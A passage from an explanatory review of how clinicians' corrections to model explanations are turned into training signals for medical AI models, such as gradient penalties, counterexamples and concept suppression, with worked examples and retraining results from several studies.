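For a review session, the developers would plant the fault in a copy of the model. They could create a shortcut like the Sunday blood test from Mr A's chart by altering the training data so that Sunday tests were associated with bad outcomes. They would then switch the day of the test for a set of patients to confirm that the predictions changed, and check that the explanations showed the day as a factor. If the explanations left it out, a failure to spot the shortcut would be due to the explanation method rather than the clinicians.

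The reviewers would see explanations from faulty and sound copies in random order, under neutral names. The person running the session shouldn't know which is which either, because a follow-up question or a pause could give it away. Telling reviewers that some models contain faults would be fairer to them but would probably make them more alert than usual. The detection rate would then be higher than in everyday reviews.

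Each reviewer should answer separately whether the prediction seems right and whether the model's reasons are acceptable. This would let developers distinguish clinicians who miss a model's bias from those who see it and follow the prediction anyway, which the Michigan trial could not do.

Suppose a panel reviews 20 faulty copies and 20 sound ones, and objects to 12 of the faulty copies and 5 of the sound ones. Its detection rate is 60%, and its false-alarm rate is 25%. Both rates are necessary, because a panel that objected to every copy would detect every fault.

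These rates show how much the panel's approval is worth. Assume that, before the review, the developers think there is a 30% chance that their real model has a serious fault. If the panel raises no objection, the chance becomes

$$\frac{0.30\times0.40}{0.30\times0.40+0.70\times0.75}\approx 0.19$$

The 0.40 is the share of faulty models that the panel misses, and the 0.75 is the share of sound models that it approves. The panel's approval reduces the chance of a fault from 30% to 19%, which is useful but not enough to declare the model safe. An objection would have raised it to about 51%. Digitale and colleagues had no such rates for the 25 clinicians who found no major fault in their breathing-tube model, so nobody can calculate how much that finding changed the chance of a fault.

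The detection rates apply only to faults like the planted ones. A panel that reliably notices when a model relies on surgical ink may still miss its reliance on a coma score that staff recorded for patients they could not assess. Small tests also leave the miss rate uncertain. If reviewers catch all ten planted faults, their true miss rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. If they catch all thirty in a larger test, the upper limit falls to about 10%.

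## How feedback on an explanation becomes a training signal

An objection on a review form changes a model only after someone converts it into something a training program can use, such as an extra image or an extra term in a formula. For example, a network that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays might produce a saliency map that highlights part of a lung and also the marker in the corner, a label that staff put on the image. The radiologist might write, "The marker in the image corner should not count." This example is realistic, since *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) cites chest X-ray systems that used hospital tags to predict pneumonia.

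Developers can act on that sentence in several ways, which require different amounts of work from the radiologist and suit different kinds of objection.

| Method | What the clinician supplies | What the developer recomputes | What else it can express |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples (CAIPI) | The region to ignore in each reviewed image | The model, using extra copies with that region altered | Any part of an input that a person can mark and a program can alter |
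| Gradient penalty | A mask over the marker in each reviewed image | The model, with a penalty for sensitivity to the masked pixels | The same, but only for models with gradients, such as neural networks |
| Map comparison | A corrected saliency map | The model, with a penalty for maps that differ from the corrected one | Where the model should look, as well as where it should not |
| Reweighting | A yes or no for each image: is there a marker? | The model, with unusual combinations counting more | Anything a reviewer can tick, such as the type of scanner |
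| Direction constraint | The direction in which a feature may move the output | The model, within that limit | "A higher PSA should not raise predicted survival" |
| Concept suppression | Example images with and without markers | The model, with less or no use of that concept | Patterns with no fixed place, such as hairs across a mole |

### CAIPI step by step

The cycle of prediction and correction described earlier comes from CAIPI, an algorithm by Teso and Kersting. The algorithm needs a small set of labelled X-rays and a larger pool of unlabelled ones.

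1. The program trains a model on the labelled X-rays.
2. It picks an X-ray from the pool, usually one whose label should be informative.
3. The model predicts pneumonia.
4. LIME produces an explanation, which highlights the lung and the marker.
5. The radiologist confirms the pneumonia and marks the corner as irrelevant.
6. The program makes several copies of the X-ray, randomizes the corner in each, and labels them all "pneumonia".
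7. It adds the original and the copies to the labelled set, retrains the model, and returns to step 2 until the budget runs out or the model is good enough.

If the radiologist marks several regions, the program makes a separate batch of copies for each. Instead of randomizing a region, it can insert a different value or borrow the region from another image with the same label. Borrowing would be a poor choice here if nearly every pneumonia image has a marker, because the borrowed corner will usually have one too.

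A linear model shows why the copies help. If two copies differ only in the corner and must receive the same score, the weight on that difference has to be zero. Real training only pushes the model toward ignoring the corner, partly because the original X-ray stays in the data with its marker. Suppose every pneumonia image has a marker and no healthy one does, and the program randomly adds or removes the marker in each copy. With one copy per image, the marker's presence or absence still matches the diagnosis in 75% of the images, originals and copies combined. This falls to 62.5% with three copies and 58% with five.

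CAIPI changes only the data, so it works with any type of model. However, the developer has to keep the original training data and store all the copies, as *Fine-tuning of explainable CNNs for skin lesion classification based on dermatologists' feedback* (Kadir, Nunnari and Sonntag, 2023) points out.

LIME can give different explanations for the same prediction, so Teso and Kersting ran it ten times and kept the parts it identified most often. They also suggest hiding explanations during the first few rounds, when a barely trained model may highlight almost anything, and giving the copies less weight when corrections may be wrong or incomplete.

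### Penalizing the gradient

The best-known explanation loss comes from Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*. The radiologist's correction becomes a mask over the marker, and the training program minimizes

$$L=-\sum_{n,k}y_{nk}\log\hat y_{nk}+\lambda_1\sum_{n,d}(A_{nd}\,g_{nd})^2+\lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2,\qquad g_{nd}=\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log\hat y_{nk}$$

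The sums run over every image *n*, pixel *d* and possible diagnosis *k*. The label *y*ₙₖ is 1 if image *n* has diagnosis *k* and 0 otherwise, and *ŷ*ₙₖ is the network's predicted probability of that diagnosis. The value of pixel *d* in image *n* is *x*ₙ_d, and the gradient *g*ₙ_d measures how fast the summed log-probabilities change as that value changes. The mask entry *A*ₙ_d is 1 if the reviewer has marked that pixel as one that should not affect the prediction, and 0 otherwise. The *θ*ᵢ are the network's weights, and *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ scale the second and third terms.

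The first term penalizes wrong diagnoses. The second measures how strongly the output would respond to a small change in each masked pixel, and penalizes the square of that response. The third penalizes large weights, which usually makes the output vary more smoothly. An image without a mask adds nothing to the second term, so the radiologist doesn't have to mark every X-ray.

With only two diagnoses, the gradient *g*ₙ_d equals (1 − 2*p*) times the gradient of the network's score, where *p* is the predicted probability of pneumonia and the score is its log-odds. If the score's gradient at a marker pixel is 2 and *p* is 0.9, the product is −1.6, and its square is 2.56. At *p* = 0.5 the penalty is zero. The penalty therefore acts mainly on confident predictions, which are the ones a strong shortcut is likely to affect. But the network can also lower the penalty by becoming less sensitive to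 the whole image, including the lungs. Heo and colleagues saw a possible case with the sugar-beet leaves, where a network trained with the gradient penalty relied on only a small part of each leaf.

Ross and colleagues recommend raising *λ*₁ until the first two terms are roughly equal, which meant a value of 1,000 in most of their experiments. A value ten times too high or too low made little difference, but with a far larger one, the penalty outweighs the labels and the network does no better than guessing. Choosing *λ*₁ by accuracy on held-out images is risky if those images have the same markers, because a network that ignores the markers may then score lower. Gennatas and colleagues faced the same problem when choosing how far to trust their clinicians.

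Ross and colleagues penalize attention to the marker rather than reward attention to the lungs because nobody knows how large the gradient in the lungs should be. It can rightly be near zero when the diagnosis is obvious. They also prefer a penalty to deleting the marked pixels because a reviewer's mask may be imprecise.

Schramowski and colleagues moved the penalty from the pixels to the network's last convolutional layer, which Grad-CAM uses to make its maps. They applied it to a photo classifier that had learned to recognize horses partly from a source tag in the bottom left corner. This is very similar to the marker problem. After retraining, the maps no longer highlighted the tag, and test accuracy fell from 78% to 73%.

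### Comparing the map with a corrected one

Kadir and colleagues train the network to produce the saliency map that a dermatologist would have drawn. Their program turns the Grad-CAM map into black and white, so that the reviewer only has to switch pixels on or off, and then minimizes

$$L=(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{cls}}+\lambda\,L_{\text{exp}}$$

*L*_cls is the usual loss for wrong diagnoses, *L*_exp measures the difference between the network's map and the corrected one, and *λ* lies between 0 and 1. The network learns only from the diagnoses when *λ* is 0 and only from the maps when *λ* is 1.

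The comparison uses the Jaccard index, a measure of overlap that Xiong and colleagues used to score attribution methods. If the network's map covers six cells of a grid and the radiologist erases the two that lie on the marker, the two maps share four of the six cells, so the index is 0.67. The loss must fall as the overlap grows, so one minus the index, here 0.33, can serve as *L*_exp.

Correcting a map involves a stronger claim than masking the marker, namely that the four remaining cells are the right ones and that the model should use nothing else. No dermatologist took part in this study. The corrected maps came from existing annotations of five structures in moles, such as streaks and pigment networks. Training on these maps penalises the network for using the colour of the rest of the lesion, which dermatologists in the audit by DeGrave and colleagues considered relevant.

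### A flat gradient is not independence

A gradient describes only very small changes, while a marker is either there or not. Let *m* be 0 without a marker and 1 with one, and let a network predict a pneumonia risk of

$$0.1+0.8\,(3m^2-2m^3)$$

The predicted risk is 10% without the marker (*m* = 0) and 90% with it (*m* = 1). But the gradient of the risk with respect to *m* is 4.8(*m* − *m*²), which is zero at both points. If every training image has *m* = 0 or *m* = 1, the explanation loss adds no penalty for the model's reliance on the marker.

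Heo and colleagues prove a more general version for a flexible type of regression. Even if the gradient is zero at every training point, the prediction can change between those points unless the model is very smooth. A developer can force smoothness by raising *λ*₂, but this may also blur the distinctions that a diagnosis depends on. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) also finds that, in linear regression without an explanation loss, there is a range in which raising *λ*₂ lowers the test error but increases the model's dependence on the shortcut.

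Heo and colleagues prefer to change the masked pixels by larger amounts and train the model to give the right answer anyway:

$$\min_\theta\sum_n\Bigl\{\ell\bigl(f(x_n),y_n\bigr)+\alpha\max_{|\epsilon_d|\le\kappa}\ell\bigl(f(x_n+\epsilon\odot A_n),y_n\bigr)\Bigr\}$$

Here *f* is the model, *ℓ* is the loss for a wrong answer, and *ε* is a change of at most *κ* to each pixel. The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, so only masked pixels change. The program searches for the change that raises the loss the most, and *α* sets how much that worst-case loss counts.

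A version that needs less computation adds random noise to the masked pixels, but it works badly on large regions because independent noise averages out. Heo and colleagues consider a case with *D* irrelevant features that each equal the outcome, and one relevant feature that equals the outcome plus noise of variance 1/*K*. The relevant feature gets a weight of *K*/(*K* + *D*). With *K* = 4, this weight is 0.8 when there is one irrelevant feature and 0.04 when there are a hundred. A marker covers many pixels, so they recommend combining altered images with the gradient penalty.

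### Reweighting and direction constraints

Example-level reweighting multiplies each image's loss by its own weight. In a set of 200 X-rays, a marker might appear in 90 of the 100 with pneumonia and 10 of the 100 without it. A developer can give a weight of 9 to the 20 images with only pneumonia or only a marker, and a weight of 1 to the rest. Each combination of marker and diagnosis then has a total weight of 90, so the marker no longer predicts pneumonia in the weighted data.

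The radiologist only has to record whether each image has a marker. But the 20 unusual images now carry half the total weight, so a few wrong labels among them could make the model noticeably worse. By a common rule of thumb, the 200 weighted images are about as informative as 72 equally weighted ones.

The method also needs unusual images to exist. In a collection of skin images that Heo and colleagues used, about half the benign lesions have a coloured patch beside them, and the paper lists no group of malignant lesions with a patch. Weights can reduce the influence of the patched images, but they can't supply a melanoma with a patch. CAIPI or a mask is more useful in such a collection. (Developers also use weights to balance groups of patients, which is a matter of fairness.)

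Direction constraints suit models trained on tables of patient data, such as the prostate-cancer model with its nine constraints. In an ensemble of decision trees, the training program can enforce them by rejecting any split that would move the prediction the wrong way as the feature increases. A soft constraint could instead penalize the gradient when it has the wrong sign. Ross and colleagues mention the direction of a feature's effect only as a possible extension of their loss.

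The direction of a feature's effect on risk may change over its range. Mr A's clinician expected his low sodium to raise the risk. If a developer required predicted risk to fall whenever sodium rises, the model would predict a lower risk for a dangerously high level than for a normal one. The constraint should apply only below the normal range.

### Suppressing a named concept

Masking every marker or hair in thousands of images takes a long time. *Towards Trustable Skin Cancer Diagnosis via Rewriting Model's Decision* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that instead uses 20 to 70 example images of each concept. From these images, the method finds a direction for the concept in the network's internal activity, as TCAV does. It then scores each new image for every concept on a list, and a small final layer makes the diagnosis from those scores.

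A reviewer can mark the score for "ruler" or "dark corner" as irrelevant, and training then penalizes the final layer's gradient with respect to that score. To find candidates for the list, the program groups similar saliency maps, and a person names the groups. However, a direction may not isolate a single concept. Rahman and colleagues had the same problem with the controls of their image generator.

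A more recent method removes concepts from a language model that reads hospital discharge notes. In such notes, the equivalent of a corner marker might be a standard heading or a line of dashes. Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes the language model's internal activity as a combination of a few patterns from a list of thousands. They subtract the unwanted patterns and retrain the later layers on what is left:

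$$\tilde h_t=h_t-\sum_{j\in S}z_{tj}\,w_j$$

Here *h*ₜ is the activity at word (or piece of a word) *t*, *S* is the set of patterns to suppress, *z*ₜⱼ is the strength of pattern *j* at that word, and *w*ⱼ is its direction. Activity that the autoencoder doesn't capture passes through unchanged, which preserves clinical information but can also preserve traces of the heading.

Mu and Chen used a language model, rather than clinicians, to choose which patterns to suppress. The model judged each pattern three times, and they suppressed it only if the model classified it as an artefact unrelated to death every time. They acknowledge that some of these patterns may carry valid clinical information and recommend that experts review the list.

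### The copy that nobody marked

Even with a correct mask and an effective penalty, the model can remain as dependent on the shortcut as before. For example, the portable machine in the hypothetical hospital, which takes grainy X-rays of the sickest patients, might also put a marker in the corner of each image, so that the marker and the grain always appear together.

In this invented example, half the patients have pneumonia. Let *y* be +1 for pneumonia and −1 otherwise, and code three clues in the same way: *c* for a shadow on the lung, *m* for the marker and *g* for the grain. The shadow agrees with the diagnosis in 80% of images and the type of machine in 90%, and their errors are independent. A linear model adds up the clues and predicts pneumonia when the total is above zero. Over *N* images, its weights minimize

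$$\frac1N\sum_n(y_n-w_cc_n-w_mm_n-w_gg_n)^2+\lambda_1w_m^2+\lambda_2(w_c^2+w_m^2+w_g^2)$$

In a linear model, the gradient with respect to the marker is its weight, so the explanation loss is *λ*₁*w*ₘ². If *λ*₂ is tiny, the best fit without the explanation loss gives the shadow a weight of 0.28 and the marker and grain a combined weight of 0.67. The marker and grain are identical in every image, so only their combined weight affects the predictions, and the *λ*₂ term is smallest when they split that weight equally.

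With the explanation loss, the ratio of the two weights becomes

$$\frac{w_m}{w_g}=\frac{\lambda_2}{\lambda_1+\lambda_2}$$

If *λ*₁ is a thousand times *λ*₂, nearly all the marker's weight moves to the grain.

| | Original model | Marker penalized | Marker and grain penalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the marker | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Weight on the grain | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Correct at the same hospital | 90% | 90% | 80% |
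| Predictions that change if only the marker is switched | 26% | 0% | 0% |
| Correct where the choice of machine is unrelated to illness | 50% | 50% | 80% |

After the first correction, the explanation is better and also faithful, since the model now ignores the marker and erasing it no longer changes any prediction. But the model still relies entirely on the type of machine, so it would do no better than chance at a hospital that uses portable machines for everyone. The repaired model in the last column scores worst at the original hospital, where a developer would probably test first.

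Real images can have such copies too. Heo and colleagues note that the benign lesions with coloured patches also appear at a consistently smaller scale. A network that ignores the patches could still recognize these images by their scale, which nobody marked.

### Finding what remains

The third column of the table is easy to fill in for an invented example because the grain is already identified. With real images, the developer needs test data in which the whole pattern no longer holds, such as portable X-rays of healthy people. Yan and colleagues built a collection of 3,576 skin images for this purpose. In each of its five training sets, every image in one class has the same artefact, such as a ruler or dark corners, but in the test set the artefact is no longer tied to that class.

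Comparing a model's ordinary results with and without the suspected shortcut can also help. In a set of skin images, some with coloured patches, Heo and colleagues found that an uncorrected network correctly classified 96.5% of the benign lesions with a patch but only 55.9% of those without one. This comparison requires someone to suspect the patch first. A cruder test is to cover the part of the image that should matter. Yan and colleagues cite an experiment in which a skin-cancer model still reached an AUC of 73% with the lesions completely covered, so it must have been using something else in the pictures.

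Repeating the review may also reveal a copy of the marker. Once a model stops using the marker, its next explanation may show what replaced it, if the display can show it. Ross and colleagues automated this process for cases in which nobody knows the right reasons. Their program trains a network, marks the inputs with the largest gradients, trains another network with a penalty on its gradients at those inputs, and repeats. An expert can then choose among several accurate models that rely on different evidence. In one test with decoy patches, the second network ignored the decoys, but some of the last network's predictions depended on them again.

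### What the formulas take for granted

All these methods assume the clinician's correction is right. If a dermatologist masks the brown spots around moles, but the spots reflect sun damage, the explanation loss will train the model to ignore a useful sign just as it would a marker. A developer could use partial mask values to reflect doubt, which Ross and colleagues list as a possible extension. If three of five clinicians object to a feature, for example, *A* could be 0.6. The formula squares *A*, so the penalty would be 36% of its full size.

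Ross and colleagues reason that if explanations faithfully describe the model, constraining them should change how the model behaves. But training can change a model's explanations without changing its behavior much. *Explainability for fair machine learning* (2020) cites work in which researchers reduced the reported importance of a protected attribute, such as sex or race, without substantially changing the model's output. A better-looking explanation map after retraining is therefore weak evidence that the model's behavior has changed, especially if the developer used the same kind of map in the loss.

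A lower loss also doesn't guarantee better predictions at another hospital, because the loss is computed on the training images. Another hospital may have different scanners, patients and practices, and shortcuts that no reviewer has seen. Training the model to ignore the marker could even lower accuracy at a hospital that also reserves portable machines for the sickest patients, since the marker would still predict pneumonia there.

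## Retraining experiments with simulated and real feedback

To find out whether a correction improves a model, researchers have to retrain the model and test it again. This requires corrections, and clinicians' time is expensive, so many experiments use simulated feedback, meaning corrections generated from existing annotations without a clinician taking part. In others, the developers write the corrections themselves or generate them with a language model. Only a few experiments recruit health professionals.

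Simulated corrections are consistent and cover every image, whereas a dermatologist may overlook a fault, outline it loosely, or disagree with a colleague about it. Experiments with simulated feedback can therefore show that a training method works with good corrections, but not that a busy clinic could supply them.

### Corrections copied from existing answers

Kadir and colleagues started with a network that could already classify melanomas, ordinary moles and benign keratoses. They took their corrected maps from annotations in the ISIC 2018 collection of skin images. They then continued training the network on about 2,000 of the annotated images in three ways: with the diagnoses alone, the maps alone, and both. They tested each version on images they had set aside.

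| Training signal | Overlap with the annotations | Accuracy | Average sensitivity | Melanomas found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses | 0.106 | 74% | 0.70 | 74% |
| Diagnoses and maps | 0.127 | 64% | 0.70 | 78% |
| Maps | 0.18 | 76% | 0.66 | 49% |

Overlap is the Jaccard index. Average sensitivity is the share of each type of lesion that the network recognized, averaged over the three types.

Even the best overlap is low. For two regions of equal size, an index of 0.106 means they share 19% of their area, 0.127 means 23%, and 0.18 means 31%. So after training on both signals, most of a typical map probably still lay outside the areas the annotators had marked.

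Average sensitivity stayed at 0.70 when the team added the maps, and they conclude that the extra loss did not harm classification. But accuracy fell by ten percentage points, because the network correctly classified only 59% of the ordinary moles, down from 75%, and moles make up most of the collection. It did slightly better on melanomas and keratoses, correctly classifying roughly two more of each, but the test images probably included only about 44 melanomas and 17 keratoses.

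Of the three networks, the one that learned from the maps alone had the best overlap and accuracy, but it missed half of the melanomas. A developer who compared only overlap and accuracy would have chosen this network, even though it was the most dangerous.

Kadir and colleagues also supplied the feedback in 20 batches. With the maps alone, overlap rose from 0.15 after the first batch to 0.19 after the last, while accuracy fell from 77% to 72%. With both signals, overlap rose from 0.12 to 0.14 and accuracy hardly changed. The researchers call the margins small and want to repeat the work with real practitioners. A dermatologist who spent one minute on each of 2,000 maps would need about 33 hours.

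In *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models*, Roy Choudhury, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) also used existing answers in place of expert corrections. Their system, FD-SCoPE, lets a clinician question a table of 159 cancer-trial records in plain language. Some answers are missing from the table. For example, it may name the drug nivolumab without stating that it blocks the protein PD-1. In these cases, a language model works out the missing value, often by writing a short program. The clinician can inspect the rule and the list of trials behind the answer.

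When an expert corrects some values, the system tries to write a program that reproduces the corrections, and stores it for later questions. This builds a library of rules without retraining the language model.

The researchers supplied the correct answers to 299 questions, from which the system wrote 24 programs. On 1,201 other questions, the share of values it got right rose from 84.6% to 92.6%. In another experiment, the corrections covered only half of the trials. Accuracy on the other half still rose from 84.1% to 90.5%, so the system had learned rules that applied beyond the corrected records.

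The gains varied by type of question. The score, which accounts for both missed and wrong values, rose from 21% to 93% for questions about dosing schedules, but hardly changed for 20 of the 31 types. For 17 questions about anti-VEGF drugs, which block the growth of blood vessels, it fell from 100% to 6% because the system applied a rule it had learned for a neighbouring type of question. Roy Choudhury and colleagues want an expert to approve every learned rule, but an expert might well have approved this one, since it could be correct for the questions it came from.

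Real corrections would be harder to learn from than simulated ones. The answer key came from fixed functions, so the system was writing programs to imitate other programs. It usually accepts only programs that reproduce at least 90% of the corrected values. If two oncologists classified trial endpoints inconsistently, there might be no such program.

### Corrections written by developers

Developers can also write a general rule and let software apply it to every image. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) did this for a skin-cancer network that relied on coloured patches, which appeared beside many benign lesions but no malignant ones.

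Their program looked for areas whose colour differed strongly from what they called the typical Caucasian skin tone. The explanation loss then penalized the network for giving those areas any importance. This avoided the need to draw masks by hand on thousands of images, but the rule could mark the skin itself in images of patients with darker skin. The table gives the AUC for each training method.

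| Training | Test images without patches | All test images |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Patched images left out of training | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Penalty of Rieger and colleagues | 0.89 | 0.94 |

The new penalty gave the best results, but leaving out the patched images gave half of the gain on images without patches. The comparison with the gradient penalty is less reliable because that method needed so much memory that the team had to train it in small batches at a low learning rate and could not try many settings.

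Part of the problem may also not show up in AUC, which depends only on how the model ranks patients. If the network raised the predicted risk of every lesion without a patch by the same amount, their ranking would stay the same, but many more healthy people might be sent for a biopsy. The most revealing test would be a melanoma with a patch beside it, but the collection has none.

The skin images assembled by Yan and colleagues are a harder test, because each artefact predicts the diagnosis in the training images but not in the test images. The researchers wrote one rule for each training set, such as "never rely on dark corners", and do not describe any clinicians taking part. Half of the images are benign, so guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

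| Artefact, and the class it marked in training | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Dark corners, melanoma | 61% | 83% |
| Dark borders, benign | 72% | 76% |
| Rulers, benign | 78% | 80% |
| Hairs, benign | 64% | 75% |
| Air pockets, melanoma | 61% | 62% |

The dark corners impaired the network's performance the most. The original network recognized only 23% of melanomas in the test images, presumably because it had learned to expect dark corners around them. After the correction it recognized 85%. The overall figures imply that its recognition of benign lesions fell from about 98% to 81%, but the original network was of little use because it called nearly everything benign.

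These gains are probably larger than a developer would see in practice, where an artefact seldom marks every image of a class. They also depended on the design of the network's final layer. With a simple linear layer and the same rule and penalty, accuracy on the dark-corner images was 47%, worse than guessing.

Editing the final layer's weights directly, as a doctor might set the asthma term to zero, gave only 55% to 57%. A dermatologist could state the rule correctly and still get a useless model because of an engineering choice that wouldn't appear on any review form.

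### A language model as the reviewer

Mu and Chen used a language model to decide which internal patterns of a clinical text model were artefacts. They tested the result on discharge notes from intensive-care patients, from which the text model predicted who would die within 30 days of leaving the hospital. About 1,830 of the 49,832 notes were followed by a death.

Compared with ordinary training, AUC was significantly higher in four of the eight corrected versions (0.858 versus 0.832 in the clearest case) and slightly lower in three. The area under the precision-recall curve, a stricter measure for rare outcomes, did not improve significantly in any version.

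Calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match actual death rates, improved more consistently, with significant gains in seven of the eight versions. But even the best version was off by an average of 13 percentage points in a group where fewer than 4% of patients died, so a doctor could not take its percentages literally.

Mu and Chen also tried deleting the suspicious headings and separators from the notes before training. In one comparison this raised the AUC to 0.855, close to the 0.858 achieved by suppressing the internal patterns, though it did less well in others. As with the coloured patches, a developer should try the simple repair before building a more complicated one.

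In another check, suppressing patterns related to mortality made the predictions worse, while suppressing the same number of artefact patterns improved them. The improvement therefore seems to depend on which patterns the researchers suppressed.

Mu and Chen also ran the corrected models on 42,548 older notes. AUC rose from 0.826 to 0.842 for the version with the clearest gain. But those notes came from the same hospital, and Mu and Chen do not present this as a test under changed conditions.

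The language model labelled the patterns three times with consistent results (Fleiss' kappa of 0.75 to 0.81 for artefacts). This does not show that the labels were correct, because a model that repeated the same mistakes would also score well.

Some of the remaining patterns deserve a clinician's attention. In one version, palliative care was among the strongest reasons for predicting death, and mentions of discharge were among the strongest reasons against it. Palliative care, like the priest's visit in the earlier intensive-care model, shows that staff already expect the patient to die. Mentions of discharge may reflect how doctors write notes more than how ill the patient is.

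### Health professionals change a diabetes model

In *EXMOS*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues (2024) put people who care for patients in charge of changing a model that classifies people as diabetic or not. Seventy nurses, paramedics, healthcare assistants and trainees worked with the model, and 30 others tried it during interviews. All 100 had experience with diabetes patients. The researchers recruited them through one Slovenian university, and 91 were under 30.

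The model was an ensemble of decision trees trained on the records of 768 Pima Indian women. The data had obvious faults, including many zeros in place of measurements.

Participants could remove an input or exclude patients whose values were too high or too low. They could also select problems, such as outliers, for the software to correct automatically. The system then retrained the model and updated the explanations. Participants could not mark an explanation as right or wrong.

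One group saw explanations of the data, including the distribution of each input and a quality score. A second saw explanations of the model, in the form of SHAP importance scores and decision rules. The third saw both. Everyone had 15 minutes to raise the displayed accuracy as far as possible from 80%.

| Explanations shown | Participants who raised the accuracy | Manual attempts that raised it | Automatic attempts that raised it |
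|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 59% | 64% | 43% |
| Model | 40% | 46% | 34% |
| Both | 89% | 75% | 59% |

The group with both kinds of explanation reached significantly higher accuracy than either of the others, which did not differ significantly from each other. (The 59% and 40% fit the stated group sizes of 25 and 27 only if the paper has swapped the two groups somewhere.)

Dropout may account for some of the difference. The researchers randomly assigned 92 people and excluded 22 who had not finished the tasks or answered every question. The group with both kinds of explanation ended up with 18 people. If the three groups were about equal at the start, this group lost around 13 people, while the others lost four to six each. It also reported the highest workload, so the people who stayed may have been unusually persistent.

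The accuracy gains also call for caution. Participants tried one change after another and kept whichever scored best on the test data, so some of them will have succeeded by luck. If the test set held a fifth of the patients, one more correct prediction would raise the score by 0.65 percentage points. The chosen changes were not then tested on new patients.

The instruction to maximize accuracy also conflicts with the purpose of a medical review. Removing a shortcut often lowers accuracy on data similar to the training data, as it did when the horse-photograph network stopped using the source tag. To follow the instruction, a nurse who removed a misleading input and saw the score drop would have had to put it back.

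The three groups did not differ significantly in how well they understood the system, how well they thought they understood it, or how much they trusted it. Everyone who used the system saw explanations, so the experiment cannot show whether explanations helped.

The interviews are more informative about medical judgment. One participant noticed the zeros and suspected that "there's something wrong in the system" rather than with the patients. That suspicion is reasonable for a measurement such as blood pressure. It resembles the discovery that staff had recorded the lowest coma score for patients they could not assess.

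Another participant trusted the model more after removing all the extreme values. Removing them could be a mistake, because a very high glucose level may belong to a very ill patient, and those patients are the most important for the model to recognize.

A third said that nurses do not consider insulin important for predicting diabetes, although some specialists might. If developers removed inputs based on such opinions, the model would depend on which profession they had asked.

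Of the ten interviewees who saw only explanations of the model, six worried that a wrong change would lead to poor predictions. Some of the 30 interviewees suggested that nurses decide on changes as a group or that a panel approve each one. People interviewed for *MEDebiaser* (2025), a system for collecting physicians' feedback on image classifiers, had similar concerns. One engineer recalled a model that had learned incorrect information because physicians had used it improperly, and a physician wanted to check the model's performance with engineers.

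*An Explanatory Model Steering System for Collaboration between Domain Experts and AI* (2024) describes the same diabetes project and mentions a third study, which brings the total to 174 participants. It again recommends combining several kinds of explanation with several ways to change the data.

### Studies that complete only part of the loop

Therapists also improved two models in a study quoted in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025). They gave nine pieces of feedback on features for each patient, and both models then performed better on every exercise. Feedback on individual patients may adapt a model to those patients, which is useful in exercise therapy, but it does not necessarily remove a fault that affects everyone.

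In other projects, clinicians gave their views but the researchers did not report a retrained model. In *Developing Interactive Systems for Enhanced Communication and Feedback Between Medical Experts*, Geerdink, Zhao and colleagues built an interface for models that detect hip fractures. Users can reject an explanation and draw a corrected region. Most of the clinicians were satisfied with the interface, and all preferred one type of model for its accuracy and explanations. These results concern the interface and the original models, and do not show that users' corrections improved a model.

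Users in the project drew regions of very different sizes, some too large and imprecise for training and others too small, a practical problem that simulated feedback avoids. Suppose one doctor draws a square 14 millimetres wide around a fracture and another draws a square 7 millimetres wide inside it. Both have found the fracture, but the Jaccard index between their squares is only 0.25, so an explanation loss that compares maps would treat them as largely contradictory.

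Vallon and colleagues tested an earlier step, whether their six clinicians could tell from individual predictions which of two prostate-cancer models better fit clinical experience. They told the clinicians the study's aim but not how the models differed. If clinicians could not tell such models apart, their preferences would be useless as a training signal. The next step would be to train on those preferences and see whether the model improves.

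### Better maps, better scores and better models

The main experiments measure different things. In this table, a dash means that a study's main results don't include that comparison. Where a study tested several versions of a model, each row shows one.

| Study | Source of the corrections | Agreement of explanations | Familiar data | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kadir and colleagues | Existing annotations | Overlap 0.106 to 0.127 | Accuracy 74% to 64% | – |
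| Roy Choudhury and colleagues | Answer key | – | Correct values 84.6% to 92.6% | Trials left out of the corrections: 84.1% to 90.5% |
| Rieger and colleagues | Developers' colour rule | Example maps only | AUC 0.93 to 0.94 | No patches: AUC 0.87 to 0.89 |
| Yan and colleagues | Developers' written rule | Examples only | – | Dark corners no longer tied to melanoma: accuracy 61% to 83% |
| Mu and Chen | Language model | – | AUC 0.832 to 0.858 | Older notes from the same hospital: AUC 0.826 to 0.842 |
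| Bhattacharya and colleagues | Health professionals | – | 16 of 18 raised accuracy with both kinds of explanation | – |

These gains cannot be compared directly, because some were measured in AUC and others in accuracy, and the shortcuts differed in strength. But the largest gain for an image model came where the shortcut had been strongest in training and then stopped working. This fits the earlier examples, in which a shortcut improved results on familiar data and worsened them elsewhere.

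Better agreement between maps and annotations is a poor substitute for either test of accuracy. In Kadir and colleagues' study, the network whose maps overlapped most with the annotations missed half of the melanomas.

None of the experiments in the table measures all three outcomes with practising clinicians. Expert-augmented machine learning comes close, because clinicians judged the rules and the researchers tested the changed model on later patients or at another hospital. HACHI does too, with a clinician on each team and one of its models tested on later patients. Neither project separately measured whether clinicians found the final model's explanations more plausible than the original's.

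An experiment could include all three measures using existing methods. Dermatologists would correct the maps for a few hundred images, and the developers would retrain one copy of the network on those corrections and another on simulated corrections for the same images. They would retrain a third copy without the images that contain the suspected shortcut. Other dermatologists would judge the new explanations without knowing which copy produced them, and the developers would test every copy on ordinary images and on images where the shortcut no longer predicts the diagnosis.

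The difference between the first two copies would show how much of the benefit remains when the corrections come from people. If the third copy did as well as the first, the dermatologists' hours of work would have been unnecessary.

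## Using clinicians' feedback to make models fairer

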